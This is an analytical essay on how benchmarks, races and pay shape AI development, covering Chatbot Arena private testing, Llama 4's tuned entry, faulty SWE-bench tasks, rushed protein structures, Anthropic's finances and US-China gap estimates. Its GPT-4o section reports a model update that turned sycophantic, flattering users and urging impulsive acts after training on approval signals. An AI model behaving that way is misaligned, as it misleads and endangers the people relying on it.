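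*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million head-to-head contests on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under false names before choosing which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March, while academic laboratories tested none.

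Testing several versions of a model raises the published score even if they are all equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the developer can publish only the highest. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of 10 will on average be about $1.5\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of 50 about $2.2\sigma$. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

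LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report in one place that their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another about 50 points for 20. They can't both be right, since more versions should bring a larger gain. LMArena objected that the researchers chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this gain disappears as new votes come in.

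LMArena's estimate seems to account only for luck. Versions can also differ in ways that voters notice, and that advantage will remain however many new votes are cast. LMArena sees no problem with this because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues agree that Arena results can affect which model a developer releases. Developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and a clear lead on Arena may decide between them. Private testing could therefore change the product as well as the score, although neither side gives an example of a developer choosing its final model this way.

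Frequent testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they increased Arena data from zero to 70% of the training mixture, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to human votes. The experiment shows that a developer could train for this style of test without making its model much better at anything else, but not how many developers have done so.

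Both parties had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They described the private testing as an undisclosed policy for favoured companies. LMArena said its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on Arena. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. After adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth. The standard version of Maverick, which Meta had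 released to the public, ranked 32nd. Scores in that part of the table were close together, so the fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven results on early problems with the software that ran the models.

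Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave a less favourable account as he left the company. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

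If LeCun is right, the controversy over the scores led to a large change in who builds Meta's models. But he also said he had had almost no involvement with the language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction. Zuckerberg also had other reasons to be disappointed. On a test of long-story comprehension, for example, Maverick answered only 28.1% of questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

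Within days of the launch, LMArena promised to update its rules, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. A year later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required any developer that wanted a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The newest version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions.

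The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version submitted and to limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. A developer can still test several versions anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw any it doesn't like. A model tested this way now keeps a "preliminary" label after its release until enough new votes come in. In its reply to the researchers, LMArena had promised that label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The rules now remove most of the benefit of luck and prohibit what Meta did, but a developer can still build its product around the tastes of Arena's voters.

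### Broken tests and marking rules

A score can also change without any change to the model. Artificial Analysis at first rejected some of Llama 4's answers to multiple-choice questions because of their wording. After it began to accept answers such as "The best answer is A", the smaller Scout model rose from 36 to 43 on its Intelligence Index and Maverick from 49 to 50, as The Decoder reported. The index has changed since then, but Scout's seven-point gain is more than twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026.

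Faulty tests have caused more trouble in programming, where SWE-bench Verified was once the standard benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 tasks based on real problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after trying to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised people to stop using the benchmark.

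The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or broken. It examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If honest solutions always failed on those tasks, no model could score much above 84% without cheating, and the leading models were already within a few points of that limit.

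OpenAI also warned that models may have learned the solutions during training. The problems and repairs are public, so a developer that collects code from the internet may pick them up by accident. This makes a small rise in the score very hard to interpret, because it could come from better programming ability or from more memorized answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark similarly, checking models' attempts and failures for signs of faulty tasks. Models may well have improved greatly in that time, but the 57-point increase measures their progress only if the tasks are sound and new to the models.

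These faults affect safety decisions as well as marketing. OpenAI tracks progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, so a company that relied on it could add safeguards too late. Contamination inflates scores, which could lead a rival to overestimate how far it has fallen behind.

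### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account, which is unusually frank about how the company decided to release the update.

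Part of the problem arose in training, where OpenAI rewards its models for answers that score well on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree too much.

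OpenAI then had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which track how a small number of users rate and use the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't test for any of these.

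OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and says it did so because users who had tried the model responded positively. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

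Before this, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements), but mainly to follow its progress over time. It has now promised to treat these, along with a model's reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said that it would:

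- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to testers' impressions;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

The case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument closely. OpenAI gave more weight to user approval, which it had measured, than to its testers' unease, which it had not. It now plans to measure more of what it had neglected and to rely less on user approval.

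OpenAI wrote this account itself, soon after a public embarrassment, and admitting a gap in its tests is more comfortable than admitting haste. Still, a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline, so the account is good evidence that it based a release decision on a metric, but not that competition drove the decision.

### Altered decisions and altered scores

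The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a measure changing a decision, because OpenAI had a warning to weigh against its numbers and says it followed the numbers. Meta's entry on Arena also involved a decision about what to build, since the company had little use for a version made to please voters outside a leaderboard based on votes. But Meta released a different model to the public, and no one has shown that the benchmark changed that model. The later upheaval at Meta would be a much bigger decision, but the evidence for it rests on LeCun's word.

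By contrast, the rescoring by Artificial Analysis changed only scores, and so did the two identical copies that Singh and colleagues entered. The SWE-bench audits changed which benchmark OpenAI recommends, but they don't show that the old one had changed what any company built. Private testing on Arena is harder to classify, because a developer that tests ten versions and keeps the best may be choosing which version to release, which score to publicize, or both.

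None of these companies is known to have moved up a release or shortened its safety testing to improve a benchmark score. OpenAI came closest to carelessness when it ran its usual tests but relied on the wrong ones.

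## Do rewards for arriving first lower the care taken?

There is little direct evidence on whether competition makes AI developers careless, because a company that cuts its safety tests short has no reason to announce it. The evidence is better in biology, where scientists also compete to be first and a public archive records how long their work took and how good it was.

### Rushed protein structures

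Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structures that scientists had found by firing X-rays at a protein crystal and fitting a model of its atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive scores each structure on how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them, and how many parts of the model have implausible shapes. These scores measure the quality of the scientists' work, regardless of the protein's importance.

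Another month of work improves a protein structure but gives rivals another month to publish first, and scientists can't see how far along their rivals are. The proteins that promise the most acclaim attract the most scientists, so delaying publication is riskiest for those proteins. Hill and Stein's theory therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important proteins.

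To test this, Hill and Stein needed a measure of how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three years, using only facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical procedure to select the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but that is enough to sort proteins roughly by what Hill and Stein call potential.

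The sample contains the first structure of each of 20,434 proteins. Teams raced each other for 7% of the proteins, and a race was 4 percentage points more likely for a protein at the 90th percentile of potential than for one at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner; the average project took about 18 months from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure is worse than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

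Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are of poorer quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Their results hardly changed when they controlled for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well. They also compared structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to solve many different kinds of protein, with other scientists. The structural genomics groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall equally with potential for both, but it fell less steeply in the structural genomics groups.

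Hill and Stein also ran an experiment within a survey of researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition they believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from what people do in a laboratory, and the government-funded groups may differ from other scientists in skill or equipment. But the two tests have different weaknesses and agree, so competition probably causes at least part of the drop in quality.

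The main cost of this haste was repeated work. Later teams usually solved the same protein's structure again and recovered most of the lost quality, but this nearly always took a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

Scientists rushed even though anyone could check their work. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that "the quality metrics are right there on every protein page". Publishing a measure of care may therefore do little to prevent rushing if the credit still goes to whoever finishes first. This weakens the argument that publishing good measures of safety would make AI developers take more care.

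### The cost of being second

Hill and Stein measured the penalty for losing in another 2025 paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. The data cover more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight, and papers that came second were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. In the paper's 2023 version, losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, so these contests are not winner-take-all.

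Kellogg Insight describes scientists' fears of losing as exaggerated, and people act on the penalty they expect. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 3% more valuable, but there is a 10% chance that a rival will publish in that month. If coming second reduces the reward by 21%, the expected loss from waiting is 2.1%, so the scientist should keep working. A scientist who thinks second place is worthless expects to lose 10% and will publish immediately. Correcting that belief could slow the scientist down without changing the reward.

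Another remedy is to increase the rewards for second place. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists in which successful habits spread. Rewarding priority led the scientists to use smaller samples, which made their results less reliable. Larger rewards for second results reduced this effect, and several journals now have such a policy, known as scoop protection. Higher start-up costs for each study also helped. This suggests that requiring every AI model to pass through a fixed set of tests might lead companies to release fewer models and develop each one for longer.

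### What carries over to AI

AI companies face the same trade-off, and they too must guess how far a rival has got with its unreleased models. The protein study also suggests that companies may hurry just because they suspect somebody else is close, since most of the high-potential proteins were not part of a race that Hill and Stein could identify.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. A scientist who deposits a poor structure faces little punishment, but an AI company can lose customers or lose a lawsuit if its model fails, which should make it more careful. However, a catastrophe caused by AI can't be undone, unlike a poor structure, which a later team can redo for $120,000. Most faults in AI models fall between these extremes. A company can often correct a model after release, which may tempt it to release earlier.

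A poor-quality protein structure is also less useful for its main purpose, whereas a rushed AI model could do everything its buyers want extremely well and still be dangerous.

### From a new model to revenue and capital

Commercial rewards for a better model can arrive quickly because most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express, and then to $4.59 billion in 2025. Customers who arrive early can also become far more valuable. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), as reported by The Indian Express, the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before.

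Older models lose their value fast. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures that Yeni Şafak cites. The Chinese firm Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and open models trail closed ones by about four months. A company can charge a premium mainly while its model is ahead. Unless followers slow down when the leader does, a month of extra testing could use up a quarter of that four-month lead.

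The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of the penalty for falling behind. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% to 45%, which Zvi blames partly on rivals' better models, but revenue still rose by about $5 billion, to $16.8 billion. As in structural biology, the loser kept a good deal of the reward. One quarter in a booming market isn't enough to tell what would happen to a company that stayed behind for a year.

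Higher expected revenue raises a company's valuation, which makes capital cheaper. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $350 billion that November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company hopes to sell about $100 billion of shares in its IPO, and that people familiar with the matter expect a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Raising $100 billion would require selling about 5% of the company at the higher valuation and nearly 7% at the lower one. In March 2025, that sum exceeded the value of the whole company. Anthropic could borrow instead, but Zvi notes that its junior debt yields around 8.5%, so interest on $100 billion would be about $8.5 billion a year.

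The weakest part of this argument is the claim that a particular model raised the valuation. The valuation rose to $350 billion after large deals with Nvidia and Microsoft, and investors may have cared more about those deals than about the Claude model released the same month.

Anthropic has also promised to pay for chips whether it uses them or not. Zvi quotes a figure of around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so slow sales would strain its finances. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover these payments for at least two years with no revenue, if it had no other costs. It could afford a few months of extra testing, even if its investors disliked the delay.

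In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years and will have to make a profit on that spending. According to Zvi, the prospectus claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. This is good evidence that companies have a motive to hurry, and Gan's estimate of how much the race adds to the danger depends on that motive being strong. It does not show whether companies have tested less as a result.

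### Testing time at OpenAI

The most direct evidence about testing is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

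OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A few days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Testing for fewer risks takes less time, whatever the reason for the change.

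The accounts of eight sources make it likely that testing time fell. It is harder to judge how much care was lost. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer new tests. GPT-4's six months of testing is also an unusually long period to compare against, since a company that releases a model every few weeks could spend that long on each only by testing several at once. But the testers knew about automation too, and at least one of them still thought the time was too short. People whose job is to find faults will usually want more time, so their complaints call for some caution, though that tendency is also useful in a tester.

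The press accounts attribute the cuts to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, because OpenAI was hurrying to release new models. But testing could also have declined because earlier models had caused no disaster and the company became overconfident, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the cause.

Connecting less testing with worse results is harder still. The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users two weeks after the report, but OpenAI attributed the problem to having no launch test for sycophancy and giving too little weight to its testers' unease. More time might have helped those testers work out what was bothering them, or it might have produced more good scores on the same tests.

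Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI promised more checks after that update, and both it and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 for safety or security reasons. Yet four large developers released twelve models in six weeks that autumn. To tell whether testing has recovered, an outsider would need the same facts about every release, such as when testers received the final version, how many hours they spent on it and how many serious faults the company left unfixed.

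### Equity and credit

Employees decide when a test is finished, and they can have financial incentives of their own. Staff software engineers at Anthropic can earn base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. But according to Fortune (2026), the company's IPO could make many employees millionaires, and the company has worried about staff putting money before its mission.

Anthropic pays much of this wealth in restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares once certain conditions are met. Most of these awards require four years of service, and all of them depend on the IPO going ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The $26.8 billion in the title is the accounting cost of awards that Anthropic had yet to record in June 2026. That is about $5 million for each of its roughly 5,300 staff, although some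 of it belongs to people who are not employees, and senior staff surely hold far more than junior ones.

These shares may not make an engineer careless. Suppose an engineer skips a week of checks, and the earlier launch raises the company's value by 0.01%. If they hold $5 million of shares, they gain $500. Someone who expects to hold the shares for four years would also lose money if a rushed model caused a scandal in the second year. Equity gives all staff a common interest in the company's growth, which may make it harder to argue in a meeting for a delay, but it gives each engineer little reason to skip a particular check.

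The incentive is stronger just before people can sell. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Sellers keep that money whatever happens later. The IPO condition has a similar effect on a larger scale, because nobody receives the shares if it isn't met. In the months before the sale, staff have reason to avoid both a weak product and a public disaster, and wanting to avoid a disaster favours care.

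Research credit goes to individuals, whereas an employee shares the gains from a rising share price with 5,300 colleagues. The protein study shows that competing for credit can lead to less careful work. Promotion works the same way as credit if a manager rewards the person who launched a product but not the person who delayed it. Hill and Stein's evidence therefore applies more directly to researchers racing for a result than to employees waiting for their shares to rise.

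Executives are in a different position because their decisions can change the value of the whole company. About three quarters of the $18 million that Dario Amodei received in 2025 was in shares and options, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that he and the other founders have promised 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. The promise weakens their motive of personal gain, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

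### Paying for safety

A company could reward safety directly. Press accounts of Anthropic's 2026 executive awards mention two conditions, staying at the company and completing the IPO, and neither depends on a safety result. It would not be hard to add a condition based on a test of the company's models. SpaceX has already tied an award to more than financial results, promising Elon Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

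The nearest known example is Microsoft, which since 2024 has made part of its senior executives' pay depend on progress in computer security. The effect is hard to isolate because Microsoft reorganised much of its security work at the same time, under pressure from the US government. A fall in breaches could come from the new bonuses, the reorganisation or luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also suggests that executives with a bonus for few reported incidents could earn it by discouraging people from reporting, as well as by making their systems safer.

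A safety bonus may work better for ordinary employees than for executives. If hurrying earns an engineer $500 through a higher share price, a $5,000 bonus for finding a serious fault is a much larger incentive. A chief executive's choice of launch date might move the company's value by several per cent, so a safety bonus would have to be enormous to matter to them.

The alternative is to pay some people the same amount whatever happens. Anthropic does this to some extent with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of the company's directors. The trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But the directors who don't work for Anthropic will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 a year in shares. About three quarters of their pay will then depend on the share price, much as Amodei's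 does.

The protein study supports fixed pay more than safety bonuses, because on important proteins, the work of scientists with the least to gain from being first suffered least. An AI company could apply this by letting people without equity decide when testing ends. It would have to find good testers willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars, or pay them enough cash to make up for it.

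## What governments measure and reward

Governments also reward AI developers with contracts, export permissions and lighter rules, and they have their own reasons to want fast development. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown by a few companies could hurt the whole economy. The numbers officials have to report also partly determine how hard they push for speed.

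### American targets

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson explain that its main goal is global dominance, on the theory that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. The White House gave no figure for the size of an ecosystem and made no single official responsible for it. But it did tell agencies to consider how heavily each state regulates AI when they award AI funding, which gives states a financial reason to keep their rules light. The plan also supports research on understanding and controlling AI, again without a numerical target.

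The Department of War, as the administration now calls the defence department, measures speed much more directly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced seven "pace-setting projects", from new ways of fighting with AI to chatbots for the department's three million staff (Department of War, 2026). He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast each project puts AI into use and how long each round of improvement takes. The office had 30 days to define these measures, according to Air University, and reports on them monthly to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for research. It also ranks a larger group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it contributes to military missions.

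None of these numbers measures safety. A serious accident would presumably lower a project's score for impact, but the risk of one would not. Hegseth also wants to remove testing and certification policies that slow deployment, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that managers judged this way will neglect careful testing.

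The department's rule for buying AI models indirectly favours speed among developers. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for future purchases. The 30 days start at release, so a company can spend two extra months on testing beforehand without breaking the rule. The rule mostly limits the time the military has for its own checks. But a customer that always wants the newest model is more likely to leave a supplier that has fallen behind.

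### China's adoption targets

China's best-known national AI target is for how widely AI is used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced an "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into industry, public services, government and other areas. The programme aims for the adoption rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council didn't define the rate, so it is unclear whether a factory that uses one chatbot would count as much as a factory run largely by AI.

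China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, coordinates the programme, while ministries and local governments carry it out. The published text sets no penalty for officials who miss the target. Officials do face regular performance reviews, and some economists have found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew faster, though other researchers have since disputed this. If promotion came to depend on AI adoption, officials could easily exaggerate the adoption figure, because it is so vaguely defined. In 2017 the province of Liaoning admitted that it had inflated its fiscal figures for several years.

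An adoption target rewards a cheap model that many people can use over an expensive one that tops a leaderboard, so it may put less pressure on Chinese developers to reach the frontier. But wide adoption also spreads any fault in a model, and the programme has no numerical target for safety.

### Eight months or two

American officials also track how far China is behind. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Nobody is directly responsible for the size of that gap, and the estimate creates no incentive for speed or safety until politicians use it to argue for one of them.

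To calculate the gap, CAISI treated models like students in an exam. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance that the model succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI used the test results to estimate each model's ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

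Other estimates measure the gap between American and Chinese AI differently. Epoch AI has compared the two countries' best models since 2023. In July, British and American evaluators jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, both give the gap as a percentage. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the Artificial Analysis scores for late November.

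| Estimate (2026) | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models from each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK–US test, July | Hacking ability of Kimi K3 and leading US models | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| Stanford, March | Best model from each country | 2.7% |
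| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

The choice of tests explains the difference between eight months and two. On CAISI's three maths tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5. Nearly all leading models pass these tests, which leaves little room for a gap. On a private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a cybersecurity test 32% to 71%. Developers can't prepare for the exact questions on a private test, which may explain part of the gap. But the cybersecurity tasks came from an existing university platform, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all of it.

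CAISI gives five fields equal weight, so the one cybersecurity test DeepSeek took counts as much as all three maths tests together. Someone who gives maths more weight could reasonably arrive at a smaller gap. The formula also gives each model a single level of ability, which fits poorly when a model is nearly level with its rivals in maths but far behind them in cybersecurity.

The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to independent measures on which the gap has stayed roughly constant instead of widening. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which limits its room to pick a convenient answer. It is also unclear which answer the government would prefer. A wide gap suggests that American chip export restrictions are working, while a narrow one supports calls for more spending or fewer rules.

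Percentage leads are especially misleading because Stanford calculates them from Arena ratings, which have no natural zero. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6% even though the models hadn't changed.

A gap in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but there is more than one way to calculate it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind closed ones, and eight points behind on its index. It also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders have recently made large jumps, because the four-month figure measures how long ago the leaders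 had the score that followers have now, however far the leaders have moved since.

The apparent gap between American and Chinese models also depends on when it is measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on LiveBench shrank from 15% early in the year to 3% in October. A month later, Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap might be growing to nine months, after tighter controls on chips and better protection against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse.

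The estimates agree fairly well that China's best released models have usually been several months behind. They are too rough to show whether the gap grew or shrank in a particular season. They also leave out both countries' unreleased systems, which a government worried about a sudden military advantage would most want to know about.

### The missile gap

Around 1960 the United States spent heavily to close a missile gap that didn't exist. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, two months later. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nobody could count the missiles, so the agencies estimated what Soviet factories might produce. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, made higher estimates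 than the Army and Navy.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and became president in January 1961. In February his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. Kennedy still asked Congress for more money for missiles in March. That September, US intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the number at about four. The United States eventually built more than 1,000 land-based missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that this was more than the country needed, and that it had planned for the largest force the Soviet Union might build.

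The mistaken estimate wasn't the only cause. President Eisenhower had begun the main missile programmes before Kennedy took office, and the military had other reasons to want them. But fear of a missile gap made cuts politically difficult, and the spending that the estimate had helped to justify continued after the estimate was dropped.

Governments have better evidence about AI, since anyone can test a model after its release, but their evidence about what China might do next is weaker. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions and resources for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Reading the 70% adoption target as a description of Chinese factories today would be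 the same mistake.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. The size of the lead matters for Amodei's plan because he accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. An eight-month lead would allow four times as much delay as a two-month lead.

Concern about America's lead over China in AI has already affected at least one safety measure. On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying that America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The revised order he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, while an earlier draft asked for 90 days, according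 to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies had their own reasons to prefer the shorter period, so concern about China may not have been the deciding factor.

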